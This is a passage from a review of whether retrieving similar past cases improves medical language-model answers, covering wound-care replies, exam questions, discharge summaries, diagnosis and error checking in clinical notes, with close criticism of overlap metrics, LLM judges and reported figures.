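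| Do I need a tetanus injection? | 4 of 7 addressed it | 4 of 7 addressed it |

Retrieving similar cases did not improve answers about stitches and tetanus. A patient who asks about a tetanus injection needs a direct answer because the decision can't wait long. Seven patients asked, and the system failed to answer three of them directly, with or without retrieved cases.

The figures for healing time are hard to interpret. Both runs used the same 93 messages, so the number with a question about healing time should be the same, but it rises from 16 to 44 and the paper does not explain why. If 44 patients asked, the zero-shot rate may have been as low as 1 in 44, and the improvement would be larger than it looks. If the count of 44 includes messages without such a question, the two rates aren't comparable. The check also counts any stated time as a success, even if it is wrong.

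The other signs are mixed. Without exemplars, stock phrases were common. Of the 93 answers, 25 advised covering the wound with a bandage and 22 advised antibiotic ointment. With retrieved cases, 45.2% of answers contained the word "antibiotic", and about 60% shared very few words with the patient's question. Karim and Uzuner describe the tone as still generic. The doctors who wrote the replies may also recommend antibiotic ointment often, since two of the three did so for the cat scratch, and a model that imitates them would repeat the advice.

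The average length of the answers rose from 18.1 words to 28.4. Expert replies average 29 words in the training set and 47 for the test cases. The model's answers were therefore almost exactly as long as its exemplars, which suggests that it had picked up at least this part of their style.

### How imitation raises overlap scores

The formulas for the two overlap metrics show how much an answer can gain by matching an expert's wording and length. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the expert's reply, allowing gaps. If this series has L words, the answer has m and the reply has n, the usual score is

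ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

One doctor's answer about the cat scratch was "No need for rabies vaccine in this situation", which has eight words. Suppose one model answers "Urgent need for rabies vaccine in this situation", and another answers "You should be fine without a rabies shot". The first contradicts the doctor but shares seven words with the doctor's answer in the same order, so it scores 14/16, or 0.88. The second agrees with the doctor but scores only 2/16, or 0.13, because "rabies" is the only word it shares.

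BLEU has the same weakness and also penalizes short answers. Its standard form is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that also appear in the expert's reply, p₂ is the same share for pairs of consecutive words, and so on up to runs of four. B is 1 for an answer at least as long as the reply. For a shorter one, B = e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reply and c the length of the answer. (The competition used a variant, deltaBLEU, which gives some expert replies more weight than others.)

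When the reference reply is 47 words long, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of an 18-word answer by 0.20 and that of a 28-word answer by 0.51. Adding ten words of the same quality would more than double the score. The effect in the competition was in the same direction but smaller, because BLEU uses the length of whichever of the three reference replies is closest in length to the answer.

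The wording of retrieved replies could also help. According to Ben Abacha and colleagues, a single expert annotated the training set. If this doctor also wrote one of the three replies to each test question, the retrieved replies showed the model the writing habits of someone whose wording it had to match.

EXL's results show how far overlap and quality can diverge. Durgapraveen and colleagues gave MedGemma-27B retrieved cases with the instruction "Strictly follow the example style". In a second approach, the same model first predicted four labels, such as the wound's location and tissue colour, and then wrote a reply from these labels and the patient's message, without example replies.

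| MedGemma-27B | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved cases | 13.04 | 45.17 | 61.85 |
| Predicted labels, no example replies | 5.70 | 45.55 | 63.42 |

With retrieved cases, BLEU was more than twice as high, but the LLM judges slightly preferred the replies written without them. The cases seem to have brought the wording closer to the experts' without improving the advice. The prompt with retrieved cases also had different instructions and a strict length limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Durgapraveen and colleagues did not submit a run with random cases or one with instructions alone, so it is unclear how much retrieval contributed to their winning score. Their paper calls the LLM judges' scores "human evaluation", although no person graded the answers.

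### Comparing the metrics with doctors' ratings

The organizers later tested how well these metrics agree with doctors. In *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), two practising doctors, one in general surgery and one in emergency medicine, rated the answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen-VL gave to the English wound questions. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on qualities including factual accuracy, completeness and writing style, and also rated the answer as a whole.

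Yim and colleagues then calculated how closely each metric correlated with the ratings. The table gives the average of three standard correlation measures, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Metric | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| deltaBLEU | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
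| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Scores on the first three metrics followed writing style more closely than factual accuracy, while the judges' scores followed accuracy more closely. Those three metrics make up three-quarters of the average used to rank the teams.

The judges were better but still unreliable. When Yim and colleagues compared two models' answers to the same question, the judges' verdicts on which was better, or whether they were equal, matched the doctors' in 59% to 64% of cases, compared with 44% for ROUGE-L. The judges also depend on expert replies. When GPT-4o was given only the question and the photographs, the correlation between its scores and the overall ratings fell from 0.38 to 0.24.

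Yim and colleagues also scored doctors as if they were competitors, comparing one of the three expert replies to each question with the other two. The doctors accepted 97.5% of one another's replies and 86.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o scored higher than the doctors on every automatic metric.

| | BLEU | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' replies | 0.047 | 0.435 | 0.552 |
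| GPT-4o's answers in *MORQA* | 0.062 | 0.450 | 0.615 |
| EXL's winning run | 0.099 | 0.456 | 0.715 |
| Karim and Uzuner, text and image | 0.089 | 0.422 | 0.554 |

Both retrieval systems beat the doctors on BLEU, and Karim and Uzuner's matched them when GPT-4o was the judge. This is partly because the models' answers were compared with three expert replies and the doctors' with only two. Still, other doctors almost always accept the doctors' replies, so a score that puts EXL's answers so far above them can't be a reliable guide to medical quality.

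The doctors in *MORQA* rated only answers written without exemplars, so Yim and colleagues could not test how the LLM judges respond when a model has learned to imitate expert replies, as the retrieval systems had. In Rabow and colleagues' work on medical images, exemplars raised the LLM judge's scores more than the clinicians'. If the same happened in the wound-care task, even the judges' scores overstate how much retrieved cases improved the advice.

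## Similar cases in other question-answering tasks

Multiple-choice exams avoid some of the problems of the wound-care task. The answer is a single letter, so imitating an expert's style doesn't improve a model's score, and a program can mark the answer without an LLM judge. Microsoft also used such exams to develop Medprompt, an early medical system built on retrieved examples.

### Medprompt and exam questions

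Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, designed Medprompt to improve GPT-4's exam scores without fine-tuning. To prepare the case store, GPT-4 wrote an explanation and an answer for every training question, and the team discarded the questions it got wrong. For each new question, the system then works as follows:

1. It embeds the question and finds the five nearest training questions.
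2. It puts these in the prompt with their answers and GPT-4's explanations.
3. It asks GPT-4 the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time.
4. It takes the most common answer.

Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, a post that accompanied the paper, gives the score after each addition to the prompt:

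| Prompt | MedQA score (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 81.7 | |
| Random exemplars | 83.9 | +2.2 |
| Random exemplars with explanations | 87.3 | +3.4 |
| Similar exemplars with explanations | 88.4 | +1.1 |
| The same, with voting | 90.2 | +1.8 |

Choosing similar questions instead of random ones therefore added 1.1 points, or about 14 questions, of the total 8.5-point improvement. Nori and colleagues warn that the gain from each step depends on the order in which they added the steps, so similarity might have contributed more if they had tested it before the explanations.

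The explanations made more difference. With the same five exemplars for every question, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with explanations it wrote itself and 83.8% with explanations experts wrote. The exemplars may have helped mainly by getting the model to reason before answering, which a plain instruction can also do.

*Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous conference submission, reports a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B. Without exemplars, the model scored 47.4%, or 64.0% when the prompt told it to think step by step. Adding five exemplars with explanations to the step-by-step prompt lowered the score to 60.7% when they were random and 61.3% when they were similar, so similar exemplars were again slightly better than random ones.

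None of these tests measured fabrication. A model can choose the right answer after writing a false explanation, and Medprompt's filter would keep that explanation in the case store. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that better prompting may make the remaining hallucinations harder to detect.

### Exemplars for a reasoning model

A year later, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested exemplars with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, running each test three times. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives the results for six sets of exam questions. The last two columns show the change from the score without exemplars, in percentage points.

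| Exam | No exemplars (%) | Five random | Five similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.6 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| MedMCQA | 81.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Japanese licensing exam | 95.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| US licensing exam, sample | 94.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| US licensing exam, self-assessment | 91.8 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

Similar exemplars lowered the score on four of the six exams. They did better than random exemplars on four, but their average advantage was only 0.2 points. On the 275-question Japanese exam, the difference between similar and random exemplars was fewer than two questions.

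Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. The exemplars were also less informative than Medprompt's because, judging by the published template, they gave only answers, without explanations. In addition, o1-preview had little room to improve, because its score was already near the maximum and some MedQA questions contain errors. The paper gives o1-preview's MedQA score without exemplars as 96.0%, but this matches the result of a vote over 15 answers (94.9 + 1.1), so 94.9% is the fairer baseline.

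On open-ended biomedical questions, the effect of exemplars depended on model size. Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the number of exemplars and compared the answers with reference texts. The smaller models did best with about three exemplars and much worse with more. Mistral-7B's BERTScore fell from 54.3 with one exemplar to 41.0 with ten. The larger models' scores hardly changed, and Qwen2.5-72B's BERTScore was 52.69 regardless of the number of exemplars. This is odd, because almost any change to a prompt alters some of the answer's wording. The exemplars may have had no effect on the larger model, or they may not have been included in its prompts.

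### Questions about a patient's own record

Liao and colleagues test retrieval on questions closer to hospital work with Med-HEAL, a system that stores a model's past mistakes. They use 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries, such as which drugs a patient went home with or how doctors treated a fracture. The model receives up to three of the patient's own summaries and answers in free text. GPT-4o judges whether the answer matches a reference answer checked by clinicians.

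The case store contains BioMistral-7B's earlier answers to these questions, right and wrong, with the reference answers. Liao and colleagues divided the questions into five parts. In each round, they used one part as the store and tested on the other four, so each model had about 192 past cases for about 770 questions. They retrieved the case whose discharge summary was most similar to the new patient's.

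They tried three kinds of exemplar: a correct answer, a wrong answer followed by its correction, and one of each. They also tried two prompts without exemplars that asked for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o accepted, averaged over the five rounds.

| Prompt | BioMistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 53.8 | 76.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 92.4 |
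| Correct answer | 52.2 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 93.1 |
| Corrected mistake | 49.7 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Both | 48.4 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 93.0 |
| Evidence first, then answer | 52.9 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 93.7 |
| Answer first, then reasons | 52.7 | 78.3 | 89.1 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Self-critique and retrieved example | 50.8 | 81.9 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 |

Retrieved exemplars on their own lowered the score in 13 of 15 comparisons. The two increases were for Qwen3, and each was under one point. Many of the decreases are no larger than the variation between rounds, so the results are better evidence that retrieval did not help than that it did harm. The clearest decrease was 5.4 points, for BioMistral with both kinds of exemplar. BioMistral's context window is only about 4,000 tokens, and a long discharge summary can fill most of it.

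The exemplars may also have been poorly suited to the task. Two patients with similar summaries may have had the same operation, but the stored question could be about blood pressure and the new one about discharge drugs. The prompt outline also includes the stored question and answer but not the summary they came from, so the exemplars could show the model what a good answer looks like, but not how to find one in a patient's record. Liao and colleagues mention trying other ways to choose exemplars, including by question and at random, but don't report those results.

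### Self-critique with a retrieved example

The last row of the table is Liao and colleagues' own method, in which the model reviews its first answer:

1. The model answers the question without exemplars.
2. It looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it finds one, it writes a new answer of two or three sentences, using its description of the error and a retrieved example of a good answer.
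4. It compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one seems worse.

After correcting for errors by the judge, Liao and colleagues report statistically significant gains in accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-8B (76.9% to 85.9%), Llama-3.1-8B (92.1% to 94.1%), and Qwen2.5-7B (91.6% to 92.8%). The gains for Qwen3-8B (96.3% to 98.0%) and BioMistral-7B (48.1% to 50.4%) were not significant. The extra steps made each question take roughly two to four times as long. For Qwen2.5, the time rose from about 5 seconds to 17.

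Liao and colleagues did not test a version in which the model criticizes and rewrites its answer without seeing a past case, so their design cannot separate the effect of the critique from that of the example. They therefore did not test their conclusion that adding examples to self-critique improves accuracy further. The critique probably accounts for most of the gain, since a correct example alone did not help these three models. The instruction to write a short answer based strictly on the summary may also have contributed.

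The study measured correct answers, not specific kinds of hallucination. Few of BioMistral's original errors involved fabricated sources, and Liao and colleagues did not classify the errors that remained after self-critique, so the results don't show whether the method reduced fabrication.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

An LLM judge sometimes rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one. Liao and colleagues adjust for this with a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If p is the true share of correct answers, the share that the judge accepts should be

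observed = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Solving for p gives

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

To estimate the two rates, three medical students marked 100 of BioMistral's answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 answers the students considered correct, so TPR is 0.954. It accepted 2 of the 13 they considered wrong, so FPR is 0.154. An observed accuracy of 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.154) / 0.80, or 80.8%. With these rates, the formula leaves a score of about 77% unchanged and moves other scores further from it, so a gain of 4 points in the raw scores becomes a gain of 5.

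The false positive rate is very uncertain because it rests on 13 wrong answers. A 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 13 runs from about 4% to 42%. An observed 80% would be corrected to about 83% at the low end of that range and 71% at the high end. The makeup of the sample is also unclear. The text describes 63 answers that GPT-4o accepted and 37 that it rejected, but the published counts are 85 and 15.

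The correction also assumes that the judge's error rate is the same for every model and prompt. Rabow and colleagues' results on medical images suggest that this may not hold when exemplars change the style of the answers.

The corrected results also don't all follow from the raw scores in the table. The formula reproduces the published figures for answers without exemplars, but not those for self-critique. DeepSeek's 81.9% should become 83.1% and Qwen2.5's 92.6% should become 96.5%, but the published figures are 85.9% and 92.8%. BioMistral's raw score fell by 3 points with self-critique, yet its corrected score rose by 2.3, which is impossible under the formula because a lower raw score always gives a lower corrected score. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5 improved in both, so the fact that they improved is more reliable than the size of the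 gains.

### Retrieving similar patients

Past cases lend themselves more naturally to diagnosis, since many people have the same disease. In the MultiDx study by Deng and colleagues, giving DeepSeek-R1 ten similar published cases raised the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was among its top ten from 44.2% to 52.3%. The share whose correct diagnosis ranked first rose by less.

Some of that improvement may not come from the cases. When Deng and colleagues reorganized the new patient's notes under standard headings, without adding outside information, the top-ten share rose to 50.2%. The length of the lists may matter too. Another model, Qwen3-14B, had the correct diagnosis in its top five for 29.5% of patients and in its top ten for the same share, which suggests it often listed only a few diagnoses. A prompt that gets the model to list more diagnoses can raise the top-ten score even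 if the model is no better at telling diseases apart.

Deng and colleagues also measured the share of the original clinicians' reasoning steps that the model reproduced. It fell slightly, from 64.8% to 63.4%, when the model was given similar cases. They did not measure whether the model invented findings or copied them from another patient.

Chen and colleagues tested *MED-COPILOT*, their system for finding similar patients, by having GPT-4.1-mini write treatment plans for 1,000 intensive-care notes and answer two sets of exam questions. Retrieving similar patients raised the plans' ROUGE-L score from 0.144 to 0.159. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.1% on MedQA, or about six questions if the test used the full set, and from 86.8% to 91.4% on clinical questions from MMLU.

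The gain on MMLU is surprising, because intensive-care records seem an unlikely source of answers to general exam questions. Chen and colleagues did not test retrieval of randomly chosen patients, which would have shown whether similarity caused the gain. For the treatment plans, the test notes and the non-synthetic half of the case store came from the same hospital database. In the main text, they describe no step to keep a test patient's other records out of the store, so some of the small gain in wording could come from near-duplicates.

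Chen and colleagues present the system as a response to hallucination, but they did not count hallucinations, and ROUGE-L does not detect them.

### Retrieving questions and answers about a heart condition

Retrieval did not perform better in the only study in this group in which doctors rated factual errors. In *Evaluating the appropriateness and safety of generative AI in delivering lifestyle guidance*, Makino, She and colleagues (2025) collected 66 questions from 16 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. One system retrieved the six most similar question-and-answer pairs from a collection and instructed GPT-4 to answer only from them. The researchers had written the pairs from a scientific statement by the American Heart Association, so they contained general advice rather than records of past patients. For comparison, GPT-4o and a heart-rhythm specialist answered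 the same questions without the collection.

Five other specialists each rated the answers to 20 questions without knowing who or what had written them. This gave about 100 ratings for each source.

| Rating | GPT-4 with retrieved pairs | GPT-4o alone | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incorrect content | 29% | 12% | 23% |
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 67% | 88% | 80% |
| Could cause moderate or severe harm | 24% | 9% | 21% |

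These ratings do not support Makino and colleagues' conclusion that their retrieval systems suppressed hallucination. Incorrect content, their closest measure to hallucination, was more than twice as common with the retrieved pairs as with GPT-4o alone. On general lifestyle questions, the rates were 43% with the retrieved pairs and 7% without them. The retrieval system did better only on diet, with 30% against 42%, and that comparison is based on four questions.

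But the study doesn't show that retrieval caused the errors. GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, and its answers were machine-translated from English into Japanese, while GPT-4o answered in Japanese. Restricting GPT-4 to retrieved text could also have prevented it from using correct information from its training. A fair test would give GPT-4o the same questions in the same language with and without the pairs.

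### Why the results differ

A past case is most useful when part of its answer also applies to the new patient. The best evidence for this is Deng and colleagues' comparison of diagnoses in the case store with diagnoses outside it, because both used the same model and search method. When the correct diagnosis was in the store, similar cases raised the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was in the top five from 52.0% to 62.1%. When it was not in the store, the share barely changed, from 36.6% to 36.5%.

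The same breakdown casts doubt on the smaller improvement, in first-place accuracy. Most of the study's other results imply that about 49% of the test patients had a diagnosis in the store. With that proportion, the two groups' scores combine to 37.8% without similar cases and 38.0% with them, but the published overall scores are 36.0% and 39.3%. The first-place improvement may therefore be much smaller than reported. The top-five improvement is less doubtful, at about 5 points by the same calculation.

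Questions about a discharge summary are different, because the answer is already in the prompt. One of Liao and colleagues' examples asks for a patient's potassium level, which was 3.1. Another patient's level cannot help, though an exemplar might show that the answer should be a number and not just "low". The harder part is finding and combining facts in a long record. BioMistral answered 74.1% of questions correctly for patients with one summary and 38.9% for patients with three. An exemplar does not shorten the record, and it takes up space in the prompt.

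Similar exemplars were only slightly better than random ones for detecting errors in clinical notes, which also fits this pattern, since the evidence of an error is often in the note itself. Exam questions fall in between, because the medical knowledge behind them recurs but the nearest stored question usually has a different answer. A strong model may also already know the relevant facts. This may be why Medprompt gained little from choosing similar exemplars, and why four of the five models in BioRAB scored lower on exam questions with retrieved exemplars.

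The atrial fibrillation study is an exception. Advice about exercise or alcohol should apply to many patients, yet the system with retrieved answers made more errors. This could be due to the difference between the two models, or the stored answers may not have covered what the patients asked, so even the most similar pair would have been of little use.

Many patients' questions depend on both general knowledge and individual facts. For example, a past case can illustrate the rule for when someone with a cut needs a tetanus booster, but applying that rule also requires the date of the person's last injection, which the past case cannot supply.

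## Using past cases to check a finished text

Past cases can also help check an answer after a model has written it. Suppose a model drafts a reply advising a patient with a deep cut to rinse it and keep it dry, but doesn't mention tetanus. A second model could compare the draft with replies that clinicians sent to similar patients. If clinicians asked for the date of the last tetanus injection in most of those replies, the second model could flag the omission to the clinician before the draft is sent.

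### Shaping and checking

The wound-care systems include past cases in the prompt while the model writes its answer, and afterwards the software checks only the format. Checking a finished text normally means that a separate step looks for errors and, if it finds one, triggers a response such as a warning or a new draft. The self-critique in Med-HEAL works this way, but the model uses the past case to rewrite its answer, not to find the error.

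A checker's recall is the share of flawed texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound texts it flags. A single accuracy figure combines the two, so it can fail to show that a checker flags almost everything.

Developers have given checkers two kinds of past case. One is a worked example of checking, such as a flawed note with its error marked and corrected. The other is an example of good work, such as a clinician's reply to a similar message, which leaves the checker to infer what is wrong with the draft.

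### Errors planted in clinical notes

Ahmed and colleagues gave nine models worked examples of checking medical notes for errors. The notes come from a dataset that Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) describe in *MEDEC*, and each has one error or none. Most began as medical exam questions. Annotators wrote the right answer into the patient's story to make a correct note, or a wrong answer to make a flawed one. The rest are real hospital notes, and medical students added errors to half of them. In one note from the dataset, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the note gives the wrong heart condition for his symptoms.

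The test set has 925 notes, of which 475 contain an error. The case store has 2,189 training notes, all based on exam questions. For each test note, the model had to determine whether it contained an error and, if so, identify and correct the sentence with the error. The table gives GPT-4.1's results. The correction score, out of 100, averages three measures of closeness to a reference correction.

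| Exemplars | Error flag correct (%) | Sentence correct (%) | Correction score | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 65.7 | 64.1 | 27.7 |
| One random | 70.2 | 66.7 | 60.1 | 26.9 |
| Ten random | 71.2 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| One similar | 71.7 | 68.1 | 62.7 | 25.2 |
| Ten similar | 72.9 | 70.4 | 67.1 | 21.1 |

The random and similar exemplars come from the same store, so the difference between their results mainly reflects the choice of cases. GPT-4.1 classified 630 notes correctly without exemplars, 659 with ten random ones and 674 with ten similar ones. About two-thirds of the gain came from adding exemplars of any kind. The choice of cases mattered more for finding the sentence, where random exemplars added 12 correct notes and similar ones another 31.

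The share of the gain that comes from similarity also varies between models. Averaged over all nine, random exemplars raised the accuracy of the error flag by 1.2 percentage points, and similar exemplars raised it by another 1.9. Every model did better with similar exemplars than with random ones, by 0.3 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 3.4 points (GPT-4o). However, Ahmed and colleagues describe using the same random exemplars for every note, so if those happened to be unhelpful, similarity would look more useful than it is.

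### Fewer false alarms, but no more errors found

Ahmed and colleagues also report recall for each type of error. Combined with the overall accuracy, these figures give the approximate number of notes each model flagged.

| Model and exemplars | Flawed notes flagged (of 475) | Sound notes flagged (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 305 | 125 |
| GPT-4.1, ten random | 320 | 110 |
| GPT-4.1, ten similar | 319 | 95 |
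| GPT-5, ten random | 455 | 247 |
| GPT-5, ten similar | 451 | 216 |

Random exemplars helped GPT-4.1 find more errors and raise fewer false alarms. Similar exemplars removed another 15 false alarms, but the model found one fewer error. Recall fell for errors in diagnosis, management, drug choice and the organism causing an infection, and rose only for treatment errors, from 41 of 58 to 48. Most of these changes involve only a few notes and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that similar cases made GPT-4.1 better at detecting errors overall. *BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) warns that exemplars can make a checker too cautious and lower its recall.

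The evidence that similar cases helped GPT-4.1 locate errors is slightly stronger. The model identified the erroneous sentence in 296 flawed notes when given similar cases and in 288 when given random ones. Most of the remaining improvement in the sentence score came from fewer false alarms, because the score also credits the model for not flagging an error in a correct note.

GPT-5 flagged about 95% of the flawed notes but also about half of the sound ones. Ahmed and colleagues consider the model valuable where a missed error would do more harm than a false alarm. It was also the only model whose correction score was no higher with similar exemplars than with random ones. It scored 62.1 without exemplars, 64.7 with random ones and 64.5 with similar ones.

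Reducing false alarms is still useful, especially because real notes probably contain errors less often than these test notes. If 50 of 1,000 notes had an error, GPT-4.1 would find about 34 of them at the rates above, with either set of exemplars. It would also flag about 232 correct notes with random exemplars and about 200 with similar ones. A clinician would read about 32 fewer false alarms, though most of the warnings would still be wrong.

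The study provides little evidence about hallucination. People planted the errors, and a language model's own errors may be easier or harder to spot. When GPT-4.1 was the checker, Ahmed and colleagues classified two of its mistakes as hallucinations with random exemplars and one with similar exemplars. They also say similar cases help with hospital shorthand, such as "SOB" for shortness of breath, but they give no figures. A store of exam-based notes probably contains little shorthand.

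### Flawed notes and their sound versions

Many of the exam-based notes come in pairs that differ by one sentence. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, use these pairs to distinguish error detection from a tendency to answer "error" or "no error" regardless of the note. A model gets credit only if it flags the flawed note and marks the correct one as error-free. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and flagging every note would get none right. But on a balanced test, flagging every note gives an F1 score of 0.67, which many readers would consider moderately good.

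Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open models without exemplars on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Thirteen of them got fewer than 25% of pairs right on average. GPT-5 mini, tested only on the English exam-based notes, got 42.3% right. When the open models flagged both notes in one of these English pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes 38% of the time on average. They often found the relevant sentence but could not determine whether it was wrong.

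A model's score on pairs cannot exceed either the share of flawed notes it flags or the share of sound notes it clears. If all of Ahmed and colleagues' test notes were paired, GPT-5 with ten similar exemplars could get at most 52% of pairs right, because it cleared only 234 of 450 sound notes. GPT-4.1 could get up to 67%. GPT-5 has the higher accuracy (74.1% against 72.9%), so choosing a checker by accuracy alone could favour the model that is worse at telling the flawed and sound versions of a note apart.

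Nobody seems to have tested whether similar cases improve the score on pairs. A similarity search would probably return nearly the same cases for both versions of a note, since changing one sentence hardly alters the embedding. The cases might supply medical knowledge that helps the model judge the changed sentence, but the search itself would do little to show which version is wrong.

### Turning past cases into instructions

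Developers can also use labelled cases to improve the instructions. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, did this with a program called GEPA:

1. A model checks a small batch of training notes.
2. A second model reads the results, including the sentences that contained errors and their corrections, and rewrites the instructions.
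3. The program tests the new instructions on separate validation notes and keeps any version that does best on at least one of them.
4. It repeats the process, combining useful parts of different versions, and finally selects the instructions with the best validation score.

Rewriting the instructions raised GPT-5's accuracy on the same 925 test notes from 66.9% to 78.5%. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, adding ten similar exemplars raised it from 67.6% to 74.1%. The two starting prompts differed slightly, but the rewritten instructions improved accuracy by nearly twice as much and required no search when checking a new note. For comparison, two doctors who checked part of the test set scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

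Accuracy on the hospital notes also rose, from 57.6% to 72.9%, although GEPA had used only exam-based notes. Some of what a model learns from exemplars may therefore be general advice that can be written as instructions. Myles and colleagues did not add similar cases to the rewritten instructions, so it is unclear whether the cases would still have helped.

Exemplars can also leak the answers. According to *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025), the system that ranked first in an earlier competition on the MEDEC notes searched MedQA, the collection of exam questions on which most of the notes are based. The system could have found the original question with the right answer.

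### Draft replies to patients

At Stanford Health Care, a language model drafts replies to patients' messages, and clinicians decide whether to use them. Chen and colleagues built a checker that shows an LLM judge examples of good work. The judge first decides whether a draft contains an error and gives its reasons. If it finds one, it chooses from 59 error codes for faults such as missing an urgent problem or greeting the patient by the wrong name.

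Chen and colleagues ran the checker twice on 1,570 messages. The first time, the judge received the message, the draft and information from the patient's record. The second time, it also received up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' replies. The prompt did not include instructions to imitate the replies or compare the draft with them directly. A physician then reviewed 100 of the messages and marked 102 errors in 57 of them.

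| Result for the 100 messages | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 43 | 36 |
| Messages with exactly the physician's error codes | 33 | 50 |
| Physician's 102 errors found | 30 | 59 |
| Errors reported that the physician had not marked | 102 | 75 |
| F1 for error codes | 0.256 | 0.500 |

With past replies, the checker correctly identified nearly twice as many errors and made fewer wrong reports. Similar notes produced a much smaller gain on MEDEC. But the checker still missed 43 of the 102 errors. It flagged only 36 messages, so at least 21 of the 57 with an error would have reached the clinician without a warning. Exact agreement includes messages where neither the physician nor the checker found an error, which could account for up to 43 of the 50 matches.

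Unlike Ahmed and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not try random examples. Any five real replies might have shown the judge what clinicians consider normal and made it less likely to criticize a clear draft. This would fit one of the largest changes across the 1,570 messages, a fall from 28% to 22.7% in the share of reported errors coded as ambiguous or conflicting instructions. Chen and colleagues report that this code was a common source of false alarms.

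For some messages, the search may also have returned the message's own thread and so given the judge the clinician's actual reply, which a checker in daily use could never have.

The reference standard is also uncertain because it comes from a single physician. When two doctors checked the same 242 MEDEC notes, they agreed on whether a note contained an error only 69.0% of the time, and choosing among 59 codes leaves more room for disagreement. Chen and colleagues also chose the 100 messages so that the automated checker had flagged an error in half of them. When using past replies, the checker flagged only about a fifth of all 1,570 messages, so its error rates in daily use could be quite different.

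### When past practice is the standard

A past reply shows what a clinician did, which may not have been right. Still, comparing a draft with past replies can reveal departures from local custom, many of which are real errors. For example, a draft might send a patient to the wrong department or promise a prescription that the clinic never renews without a visit. General medical knowledge would not reveal these mistakes. However, Chen and colleagues found that the checker often missed errors in clinic procedure, sometimes even when the retrieved replies showed the correct procedure.

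Correct advice can also differ from usual practice. Suppose that doctors at a clinic routinely renew sleeping pills by message, and a draft asks an older patient to come in first because the pills increase the risk of falls. The checker might flag this draft because it differs from every similar past reply, even though its advice is safer. A draft that simply renewed the pills would match those replies and probably pass. Chen and colleagues' search makes this problem more likely because it looks only for past messages to the same physician, so one doctor's habits can become the standard.

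Differences in style may also look like errors. With past replies in the prompt, "message too short" rose from 5.8% to 7.9% of the errors reported, and "lack of empathy" from 6.7% to 8.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that these increases reflect how clinicians write. A short reply may still contain everything the patient needs.

Errors that clinicians tend to overlook are a harder problem. Chen and colleagues report that missed urgent problems and missing advice on when to seek help made up a larger share of the errors in drafts that clinicians used than in drafts they discarded. The evidence is thin, because the checker found only 36 errors in the 132 used drafts, and each difference amounts to at most two errors. But if the pattern is real, the archive will contain replies with the same omissions, and a new draft that leaves out the same advice will look normal.

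Faulty drafts can enter the archive in the same way. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarized by Epocrates, primary care doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty AI drafts unedited. Replies like these could later serve as examples for the checker.

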